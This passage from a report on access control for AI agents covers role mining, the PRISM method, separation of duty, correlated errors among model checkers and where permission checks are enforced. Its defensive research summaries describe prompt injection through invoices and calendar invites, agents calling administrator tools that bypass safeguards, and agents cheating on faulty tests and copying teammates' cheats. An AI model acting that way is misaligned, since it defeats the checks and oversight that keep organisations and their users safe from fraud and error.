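where UPA is the set of pairs marked 1 in the table. The role mining problem is to do this with as few roles as possible. Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008), in *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*, credit its formal definition to a 2007 paper by Vaidya, Atluri and Guo.

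Deciding whether a given number of roles is enough is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every table, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible roles. Four permissions allow 15, but 47 allow about 140 trillion, and the algorithm has to choose a combination of them. Even guaranteeing a number of roles close to the minimum is hard in the worst case.

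Real tables are often easier than the worst case. Ene and colleagues' method found the smallest number of roles for all nine tables they tried, within minutes. For seven of them, repeatedly removing entries that any solution for the remaining entries would also cover was enough. A faster approximate method they tested used only 2% more roles than the minimum on average.

A bigger difficulty is that the smallest set of roles may not be the best one. In the table above, Role 3 could instead be {`read_supplier`, `send_email`}. Agents C and D already have `read_supplier` from their other roles, so the table would stay the same and there would still be three roles. But the next agent to receive Role 3 could email supplier records to anyone. Nothing in the table would lead the algorithm to choose one version over the other. *Mining roles with semantic meanings* identifies finding roles that mean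 something to the organisation as a problem that earlier methods had not adequately addressed.

Mining also copies mistakes. Agent E can both read invoices and edit bank details, a combination that a criminal could exploit by sending a false invoice. If someone gave it the second permission by accident, an exact method will preserve the mistake and make it look deliberate. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* warns that matching such mistakes makes matters worse, and discusses methods that allow a limited number of differences from the original table. These methods still cannot identify which entries are wrong. An unusual permission could be left over from an old job, or an agent could need it once a year to close the accounts.

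For these reasons, Ene and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. An algorithm can propose roles for managers to correct and approve, or it can complete a set of roles that managers have started.

### Why past use does not show what an agent needs

A new agent has no existing permissions from which to mine roles. An organisation could copy permissions from a clerk who does similar work, but a clerk's access is often too broad for an agent. It could instead give the agent every tool for a trial period, record which ones it calls, and mine roles from that record. However, the tools an agent uses when all are available can differ from the ones it needs.

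AI agents can choose tools with broader privileges than a task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had broader privileges than necessary. The researchers made the narrower tools fail at times with temporary faults, such as connection errors. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the narrower ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

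Failures had a strong effect on some models. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A log of those sessions would contain many calls to powerful tools, and a mining algorithm could easily treat those tools as ones the agent needed, even though a few dropped connections had caused the calls.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using unnecessarily broad tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became much more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but one used broad tools only slightly less often, and the other's use of them rose from 50.4% of tasks to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at choosing narrow tools worked better, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%, but that is still high enough to require a permission check.

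### Testing need by removing tools

A more direct way to find out whether an agent needs a tool is to remove it and run the task again. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a method around this idea. They run an agent in a sandbox, a simulated environment that they can reset after each attempt, and change which tools it has. For a task τ and a set of available tools *S*, they measure how necessary a further tool *t* is by the difference it makes to the chance of success:

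necessity(*t* | τ, *S*) = Pr(success with *S* and *t*) − Pr(success with *S* alone)

The result depends on *S* because tools can replace one another. If an agent has two tools that can read a log file, removing either one makes no difference, but removing both makes the task impossible. Testing tools one at a time would wrongly suggest that the agent needs neither, so PRISM also tests combinations.

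In one case, an agent that assists a technical operations team has 47 tools for the terminal, cloud storage, issue tracking, team messaging and email, and 21 of them are high-risk. One common task is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The agent succeeds at this 93% of the time with all its tools. Its success rate falls to 5% without the tool that reads files from cloud storage, and to 8% without the one that creates issues. Removing the terminal makes no measurable difference.

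The agent used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its runs, often enough for a method based on frequency to classify the terminal as necessary. But when Luo and colleagues removed it, the agent read copies of the logs from cloud storage instead. Under the role that PRISM produced for this task, an attacker who planted instructions in a log could trigger only one high-risk action, creating an issue.

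### How PRISM turns tests into roles

Nobody could test every possible set of 47 tools, so Luo and colleagues test only a sample, using 512 sandbox runs for each of their three collections of tasks. They train a separate model on the outcomes to predict whether a task will succeed with any given set of tools. They choose runs whose outcome is uncertain, favouring sets that contain high-risk tools or leave the agent with few tools overall. They also assume that extra tools do not make an agent less likely to succeed, which reduces the number of runs needed.

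The next step groups tasks into roles. If there are too few roles, very different tasks share one, and either some of them fail or the role becomes too broad. Adding too many gives administrators more to review for little gain. PRISM plots this trade-off and picks the number of roles at the bend in the curve, where adding more stops helping much. This number averaged 6.7 over repeated trials.

The agent needs its permissions before it starts work, so another trained model assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description. It assigned the right role 94.6% of the time. When the model is uncertain between two roles, the agent gets only the tools that both roles allow, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

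PRISM then prunes the roles further by considering what an attacker could do with each one. Its measure is the blast radius, the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach after taking over one point in an agent's session:

BR(*m*, *e*) = |Reach(*e*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

Here *m* is the set of tools the agent may call, *e* is the tool through which the attacker enters, and *H* is the set of all high-risk tools. Reach(*e*, *m*) contains every permitted tool that the attacker can reach from *e* by following links. PRISM links two tools if the output of one has the right form for a required input of the other, or if text from one regularly reappeared in calls to the other during test runs. It assumes that the attacker enters at the worst possible point and searches for the set of tools that keeps this worst case small while keeping the predicted success rate acceptable.

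In the accounts office, four of the original seven tools change something or send information out: `create_payment`, `approve_payment`, `edit_bank_details` and `send_email`. If an attacker who gets in through an invoice can reach every tool the agent has, the blast radius is as follows:

| Roles of the agent | High-risk tools within reach | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice Reader | None | 0% |
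| Payment Preparer | `create_payment` | 25% |
| Invoice Reader and Correspondent | `send_email` | 25% |
| All five roles | All four | 100% |

The two middle rows have the same score because the measure counts every high-risk tool equally, even though a payment still needs someone's approval and nobody can take back an email. The measure would also count a shell as a single tool, so a low score means little if one of the remaining tools is very general.

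### Results

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools, drawn from three public collections: AgentDojo, which includes prompt injection attacks, τ-bench, and ToolEmu, which has the highest proportion of high-risk tools. They compared PRISM with giving the agent every tool and with several other methods. RoleMiner and generalised noise role mining (GNRM) mined roles from records of the calls that agents made with full access. Progent enforces rules that developers write about tool calls.

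| Method | Tasks completed | Tools per role | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| GNRM | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

Progent has no roles, so its tool count is the average number of tools an agent could successfully call in a session. The researchers wrote Progent's rules themselves from its documentation, and someone with more experience of the system might have got better results.

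With PRISM, agents had less than a quarter of the tools they had with full access and completed almost as many tasks. The difference in task success was not statistically significant, though this does not prove that there was no loss. The mined roles left out tools that agents needed only occasionally, which made tasks fail, and kept high-risk tools that agents called often but did not need.

The researchers also ran PRISM with call frequency in place of the removal tests. Task success fell to 69.5% and the blast radius roughly doubled, to 31.2%. This is the study's clearest evidence that the tests matter, since the rest of the method stayed the same. When the researchers kept the tests but left out the step that considers an attacker, task success hardly changed, but the blast radius rose to 27.3%. The number of tools in a role is therefore an incomplete guide to its danger. GNRM's roles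 also had fewer tools than RoleMiner's but a larger blast radius.

The blast radius is a calculation of what an attacker could reach, so Luo and colleagues also ran the 486 prompt injection cases that come with AgentDojo. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures with PRISM occurred in tasks that needed permission to change something, so removing the permission would also have stopped the work. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knew a role's tools could write instructions to suit them.

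### Limits of the evidence

All three collections use simulated environments, where tools return a narrower range of results than they would in a working company. An agent that can do without a tool in the sandbox may need it when a real log is missing or a supplier sends an invoice in an unusual format. PRISM's results were weakest on ToolEmu, the collection with the most tools, with 71.3% of tasks completed and a blast radius of 23.6%.

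PRISM also assumes that an agent's tasks stay much the same. If people start asking for new kinds of work, the old roles will cause more failures and users will have to approve more requests for extra tools. Agents also sometimes do worse with more tools to choose from, contrary to the assumption that extra tools never hurt. The calculation of what an attacker can reach is incomplete too. In a check of 200 cases, it found 93.8% of the reachable tools and missed some links where an agent passed on a password or key in ordinary prose.

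Luo and colleagues tested only single agents, so the results do not show what happens when several agents with small roles pass work to one another. Results varied little among the four 2024 models they used (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B), but newer models could change them. A more capable model may find ways to finish a task with fewer tools, but it may also be able to do more damage with the tools it has. An organisation that relied on removal tests would need to repeat them whenever it changed an agent's model.

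## Separating conflicting duties between agents and people

Giving one account two roles can be dangerous even if each role is safe on its own. In the accounts office, an account that holds both Payment Preparer and Payment Approver can create a payment and then approve it. Separation of duty is the rule that no single party may perform every step of a sensitive process, so that fraud or a serious error requires at least two parties.

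Ferraiolo and Kuhn used the example of paying a bill. One transaction initiates the payment and another authorises it, and no individual should be able to execute both. Only some work needs this separation. An organisation would restrict who can authorise payments, but not who can send a suggestion to the administrator.

Separation of duty is older than RBAC. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) traces it in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that if a lock needs two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Clark and Wilson gave another reason for it. A computer cannot verify that goods have arrived in a warehouse, but if different people record the order, the delivery and the invoice, a false entry by one of them is unlikely to match the other records.

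The 2004 standard recommends giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, to make collusion less likely. This advice is easy to overlook with staff because they differ anyway, but two agents may not differ at all.

### The static rule

A static rule limits which roles a user can hold. The standard writes it as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is a number of at least 2. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set:

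∀(*rs*, *n*) ∈ SSD, ∀*t* ⊆ *rs*: |*t*| ≥ *n* ⇒ ⋂ assigned_users(*r*) = ∅, taken over every role *r* in *t*

SSD is the organisation's list of such pairs, |*t*| is the number of roles in *t*, and the intersection ⋂ contains the users who hold every role in *t*. The formula requires this intersection to be empty whenever *t* has *n* or more roles.

Suppose the accounts office sets *rs* = {Supplier Editor, Payment Preparer, Payment Approver} and *n* = 2. Ruth edits supplier records, an agent prepares payments and a supervisor named Maria approves them:

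- assigned_users(Supplier Editor) = {Ruth}
- assigned_users(Payment Preparer) = {agent}
- assigned_users(Payment Approver) = {Maria}

No name appears twice, so no two roles share a member. If an administrator tries to make the agent a Payment Approver as well, the system must refuse, because the last two sets would then both contain the agent.

If *n* is too high, one person can still commit fraud. The standard gives an example of a purchasing process with four roles, where no one may hold three of them. With *n* = 3 in the accounts office, no single account could edit bank details, create a payment and also approve it. But Ruth could be both a Supplier Editor and a Payment Approver. She could wait for a colleague to prepare a genuine payment, change the supplier's bank account to her own, and approve the payment. Setting *n* to 2 prevents this.

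Inheritance can make the rule ineffective. Suppose the office gives Omar the Manager role described earlier, which inherits from both Payment Preparer and Supplier Editor. Because Manager is the only role assigned to him directly, the three sets above stay the same and the formula still holds, even though he has the permissions of both roles.

For systems with a hierarchy, the standard therefore replaces assigned_users with authorized_users, which includes people who have a role through inheritance:

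authorized_users(Supplier Editor) ∩ authorized_users(Payment Preparer) = {Ruth, Omar} ∩ {agent, Omar} = {Omar}

The intersection is no longer empty, so the system must reject the arrangement, which means nobody can be a Manager while the rule is in force.

Even a correct static rule guarantees only that several parties take part. Ruth could change a supplier's bank account and wait for the agent and Maria, both acting properly, to pay the supplier's next genuine invoice. One of them would have to notice the new account to stop the theft. Maria cannot look for it in the supplier's record, because the office's Payment Approver role does not include `read_supplier`.

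### Dynamic rules

A dynamic rule lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them together. In the standard it is again a pair (*rs*, *n*), this time applying to the active roles of each session *s*:

∀*s* ∈ SESSIONS, ∀(*rs*, *n*) ∈ DSD: |*rs* ∩ session_roles(*s*)| < *n*

DSD is the list of dynamic rules. The standard's example is a shop employee who can work as either Cashier or Cashier Supervisor. A supervisor acknowledges corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. Before switching to the supervisor role, the employee must drop the Cashier role, which closes the drawer.

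The safeguard in this example depends largely on closing the drawer, and the accounts office has no equivalent step. A clerk with both payment roles could create a payment as Payment Preparer, end the session, then start another as Payment Approver and approve the payment. This obeys the rule because the two roles are never active together. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules do not enforce separation of duty at all. They see the rules as a form of least privilege, because they reduce what a user can do at any one time. The standard also describes them as support for least privilege.

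Ferraiolo and Kuhn used the term "dynamic separation" differently in 1992. They thought a static ban could be too rigid for business, costing more than the fraud it prevented. Their policy let the same person initiate some payments and authorise others, but not authorise a payment that he or she had initiated. Two clerks in an office could then approve each other's payments.

A system cannot enforce this policy by looking only at roles. It also needs the user's identity and a record of who created each payment. If creator(*p*) is the user who created payment *p*, the condition is:

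may_approve(*u*, *p*) only if `approve_payment` ∈ perms(*u*) and creator(*p*) ≠ *u*

Such a record also closes a gap in static rules. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders some goods, loses permission to place orders, and then gets permission to authorise payments. He can then authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An employee would have to change jobs to do this, but an agent whose roles change at each step of a task could do it within minutes.

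With agents, the office has to decide whose identity to compare. Suppose Maria asks an agent to create a payment and then approves it herself. The creator is the agent's account and the approver is Maria, so the condition holds, but one person made both decisions. It would be safer to record the person and the agent behind each step and require that the two steps have nobody in common. Here the creation involved {Maria, agent} and the approval involves {Maria}, so the system would block the approval. For an agent that works overnight without a user, the office should also count anyone who can change its instructions as involved in its steps.

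### What mutually exclusive roles guarantee

Two roles are mutually exclusive if a rule forbids users to combine them. Kuhn (1997) asked when this is enough, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. He began by defining the goal. If *C*(*t*) is the set of permissions needed for a sensitive task *t*, then no user's roles should together provide all of them:

∀*t*, *u*: *C*(*t*) ⊈ perms(*u*)

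Making two roles exclusive does not always separate their duties, because other roles can include the same permissions. Suppose the office makes Payment Preparer and Payment Approver exclusive, then creates a Holiday Cover role that includes `approve_payment`. A clerk with Payment Preparer and Holiday Cover can create and approve a payment without breaking the rule.

Kuhn proved that the goal is met if the system checks exclusion when it assigns roles and no exclusive role shares a permission with any other role. He called the second condition complete exclusion. Partial exclusion requires only that each exclusive role have some permission the other lacks. This is necessary for the goal but not sufficient.

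Complete exclusion is stricter than most offices would want. Invoice Reader and Payment Approver both include `read_invoice`, so the accounts office would fail the test over a harmless permission. Kuhn suggested putting the sensitive permissions in roles of their own, which other roles can inherit. The office could create three small roles, one each for `edit_bank_details`, `create_payment` and `approve_payment`, and make them mutually exclusive. Holiday Cover would then have to inherit the small approval role, and the system would detect the conflict.

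Kuhn also showed that no usable role can be senior to two exclusive roles, so a system with any exclusive roles cannot have a working "root" role that includes everything. For the same reason, a setup that runs an agent as an all-powerful administrator cannot also have separation of duty. Exclusive roles can still share a junior role, such as a basic one for all employees.

Li and colleagues separated the policy an organisation wants from the rules it uses to enforce it. A policy specifies a set of permissions and the minimum number of users, *k*, who may together hold all of them. For example, an office might require that ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment be split among at least three people. A list of mutually exclusive roles is only a way to enforce the policy, and may stop doing so when someone changes a role's permissions.

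Checking whether users obey a list of exclusive roles is fast. Checking the policy directly means making sure that no group of *k* − 1 users together holds every permission. With 60 accounts, this takes 60 checks if *k* is 2, 1,770 if *k* is 3, and 34,220 if *k* is 4. In general the problem is coNP-complete, so, as with role mining, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

It is just as hard to prove that a list of exclusive roles guarantees a policy for every possible assignment of users. This is true even in the simplest case, where the roles are exclusive in pairs and the policy is that no single user may hold all the permissions. Li and colleagues found this surprising, since people had relied on exclusive roles for years without asking the question.

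The difficulty is less serious in practice. The proof depends on the number of roles, not the number of users, and an organisation has to repeat it only when the roles change. Li and colleagues also showed how to convert the question into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. For a policy with *k* = 2, an office can skip the proof and list each account's permissions. An organisation that generates new roles for its agents every week would need to run one of these checks every week.

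### Whether separate accounts make separate judgements

All these checks count users. They rely on two users being two people, each of whom might notice the other's mistake or refuse to join in a fraud. Two agents with separate accounts may not check each other in this way if they run the same model, read the same material or work for the same person.

Suppose one agent is a Payment Preparer and another is a Payment Approver. A criminal sends an invoice containing a hidden note that the supplier has changed banks and that staff have confirmed the new account by telephone. Both agents read the invoice, as their roles allow, and if the note persuades one, it may well persuade the other. A single note could therefore get a fraudulent payment approved even though the agents' accounts satisfy every rule above. To get past two clerks, the criminal would have to deceive each of them or bribe them,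 which is riskier.

Even without an attacker, two models may make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

FA stands for false agreement, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. Suppose two agents each accept 10% of fraudulent invoices:

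| Correlation between their errors | Fraudulent invoices that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

With perfect correlation, the second agent adds nothing. The two middle values come from the study by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

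Pairing models from different families only slightly reduced how often both accepted a false claim, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. An office choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy on the task before its manufacturer.

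Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. Wrong answers were more likely to match when the models came from the same company or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that better models' mistakes are more alike.

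Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models provided. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.391). All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using another kind of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of automated judges called decision models were correlated with those of language models.

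None of these studies involved payments or an attacker. They measured overlap on fixed questions and grading tasks. An attacker can search for wording that deceives both checkers, so the overlap could be larger under attack.

### How one agent's cheating affects others

Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions that forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. The agent could honestly fail the test or report it as faulty, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

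Each agent had its own copy of the problem. In the team experiments, it could also open a record of its teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted them. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence.

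In one experiment, a separate agent running the same model as the workers reviewed their work and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model can catch a fault it might commit itself, at least when the rule is clear and the fault is visible in the code. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, though, and still influenced other workers. Of the 172 workers who then saw them, 59 cheated too.

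Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that appeared in the record without a label, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning.

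Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

The experiments all used programming tasks with one kind of fault, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also did not hold conflicting roles. Still, the results are relevant to an accounts office that lets its approving agent browse earlier payments, because the agent may treat an improper past approval as a precedent. Starting afresh for each payment should help. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was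 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

An agent that notices a problem also needs some way to stop it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a flaw in the grading program, and the trick for exploiting it spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it. The accounts office could give a checking agent permission to put a payment on hold, which is much less dangerous than permission to approve one.

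### Choosing a checker

An organisation can make the second party more independent in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Checker | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person who did not request the work | Knowledge from outside the system | Approves out of habit or without enough information |
| A different model | Some mistakes that differ from the first model's | Shares many mistakes and may believe the same hidden text |
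| A model with different inputs | No exposure to text in the original document | Misses problems that its own inputs do not show |
| A fixed program | A decision that persuasive text cannot change | Checks only what its programmer thought of |

Many human approval prompts do not separate duties, because the agent typically asks the person it is working for. If Daniel tells an agent to pay a bill and then clicks "allow", he has confirmed his own request. His approval may catch the agent's mistake, but it cannot stop him from committing fraud.

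Some evidence also supports Fisher and Galluzzo's concern about people who receive too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do. These figures cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not measure how often human review fails.

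*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing requests does not always work. One interviewee refused several, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

Even an attentive approver may miss a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A payment of the right amount to a known supplier looks fine unless Maria can also see that someone changed the supplier's bank account an hour ago. The paper also cites research showing that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them, and that the action a user approves can differ from the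 one the system carries out. Approval should therefore apply to an exact amount and bank account, and lapse if either changes.

Changing what the approving agent reads is often more useful than changing its model. An agent that never sees the invoice's text cannot follow an instruction hidden in it. The office could give it only the amount, the invoice number and the supplier's payment history. Those fields must come from a source the preparing agent cannot alter, or that agent could pass on false information. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code from programming agents only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

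A fixed program suits the parts of the check that follow exact rules. It can compare the payment with the order, confirm that the invoice is unpaid, and pause any payment to a recently changed account. But it cannot judge whether an unusual invoice is reasonable, and it may contain errors.

In the accounts office, these methods work best together. The agent prepares payments, and a program rejects those that fail the exact checks. Maria approves the rest on a screen that shows recent changes to each supplier's record. For a new bank account, she telephones the supplier on a number the office had before the invoice arrived, so a criminal who wrote the invoice would not control who answers.

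## Enforcing permissions outside the model

The accounts office can define narrow roles and separate conflicting duties, but these measures limit an agent only if a program blocks calls outside the agent's role. Telling the model its role, without such a program, does not enforce these limits.

### Roles written into prompts

Suppose the office begins an agent's instructions with "You are an Invoice Reader. Use only `read_invoice` and `read_supplier`." The model reads this description of a role in the same input as any instruction hidden in an invoice. If the model produces a call to `edit_bank_details`, the description cannot stop the call from running, because it is only a request to the model. Stopping the call requires a control that compares it with the agent's permissions and refuses it.

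The sentence describing the agent's job is still worth including, because it will help the agent waste less time on calls that the system refuses. Instructions also matter when a role includes several tools that could do the same task, since a permission check allows any of them and the model chooses.

### How models choose among permitted tools

Yang and colleagues showed how this choice can go wrong, using tasks that each offered three narrow tools and three broad ones. In one task, an agent running a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that the service was briefly unavailable, with an instruction to retry. The agent instead called an administrator's tool that enrolled the student without applying the usual constraints, although it had not tried the other two narrow tools.

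The researchers had to make sure the narrow tools were good enough, since otherwise choosing a broad one might have been sensible. Two AI models checked that each tool could complete its task alone, and human reviewers then rechecked the tasks. During the test, each narrow tool failed on the first call and worked on the second, so an agent could always succeed by retrying.

Models broke some kinds of limits more often than others. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, used a broad tool too early in 45.7% of tasks where the broad tools bypassed a safeguard, 42.4% where they used administrator authority, and 13.1% where they affected more people or systems than necessary.

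Instructing models to follow least privilege reduced their use of broad tools, but it helped less once the narrow tools had started to fail. Training had a larger effect. The researchers first trained models on about 2,000 example sessions, then had them practise with a program that scored them highest for finishing with narrow tools and lowest for using a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Besides the improvement in Qwen3-8B described earlier, this lowered the rate to 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of that model that reasons before acting. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit of training, because narrow tools in the practice sessions failed once and then worked, as they did in the test.

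Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried labelling the tools. They added a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models with the labels, with Yang and colleagues' instruction, with both and with neither. As a control, they also tried an irrelevant label giving each tool's response time. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

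| Help given to the model | Used a broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved the premature use of broad tools, but mostly by delaying it. In one task, without the labels or the instruction, the model tried a narrow tool once and then switched to a broad one. With the labels, it tried all three narrow tools once and used the same broad tool after each had failed. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, and the retry worked.

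Yang and colleagues' main measure excludes these delayed cases because it counts the use of a broad tool only if the agent has not yet tried every narrow one. By that measure, the model Kimi K2.5 chose badly in 18.0% of Parkinson and colleagues' tasks, but it used a broad tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in only 7.9%. It usually stopped and reported the faults instead of retrying, so it finished only 19.9% of its tasks. Even under the most helpful condition, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks without using a broad tool.

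The exact rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Llama-3.1-8B used broad tools prematurely in 55.9% of tasks in the earlier study and 12.9% in the later one. The later study also included a smaller test on two Qwen3 models, in which the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. The labels kept most of their effect, which suggests that a model will follow a wrong label too. Someone who can edit a tool's description might therefore make a dangerous tool look harmless.

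Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels in addition to enforcement. In both studies the agents had permission to use all six tools, so a permission check would not have blocked the broad ones. An office that wants an agent to use only narrow tools has to leave the broad ones out of the agent's role and enforce that role.

### Four places to check a call

Suppose an agent holds only the Invoice Reader role, and an invoice contains a hidden instruction to call `edit_bank_details` with a criminal's account number. The office can prevent the change by leaving that tool off the list shown to the model, or by blocking the call at a gateway, through the access token, or at the supplier database.

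Hiding tools from the model is better at preventing accidents than attacks. If the server leaves `edit_bank_details` off the list it sends to this agent, the model is unlikely to call the tool by mistake. But the invoice can include the tool's name, and if the model then calls the tool and no other program checks the call, the server will run it.

A gateway is a program that receives an agent's calls before they reach the tools. It looks up the agent's active roles and refuses a call to `edit_bank_details` if none of them permits it. It can also check the call's arguments and keep one log for many tools. Its main weakness is that a call might bypass it. For example, an agent with a shell might connect to a tool server directly. The office can prevent this by making the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway and by keeping the servers' passwords and keys away from the agent.

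If the call does reach the tool server, the server can check the access token sent with it. This token only allows reading invoices and supplier records, so the server refuses to change anything. The check works whether or not the call came through the gateway. However, a token carries the permissions granted when it was issued. If an administrator removed one of the agent's roles five minutes ago, an unexpired token may still include that role's permissions.

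Finally, the supplier database can make its own check, which matters if a fault in the tool server means it fails to check the token. The database checks the account the tool server logs in with. If the server uses a read-only account for this agent, the database refuses the change. If it uses one powerful account for everybody, the database accepts the change, and the tool server has become a confused deputy.

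| What goes wrong | Tool list | Gateway | Token | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a tool outside its role | Makes this less likely | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the server's account is narrow enough |
| A call goes around the gateway | No protection | No protection | Refuses if the scope is missing | Refuses if the server's account is narrow enough |
| An administrator has just removed a role | No protection until the list changes | Refuses if it looks up roles each time | Allows the call until the token expires | Depends on the server's account |
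| A tool described as read-only also changes data | No protection | Allows the call | Allows the call | Refuses if the server's account is read-only |
| A hidden instruction leads to a call the role permits | No protection | Allows the call | Allows the call | Allows the call |

The last row is the hardest. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check can refuse access to the salary system because the task doesn't require it. Email is harder to control if the assistant has permission to send it. The email service receives a valid token and an outside address, and without more information it must either block all outside email or allow this message.

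A program that follows the whole session could connect the email to the text of the invitation, but it would miss any call that bypassed it. Checks close to the model generally have more information about the task, while checks close to the data are harder to avoid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several layers, although this adds delay. A simple permission lookup takes microseconds, but they estimate that judging a call against its task, its arguments and the chain of people and agents behind it may take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, and reusing earlier decisions to save time would weaken complete mediation.

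### What MCP requires

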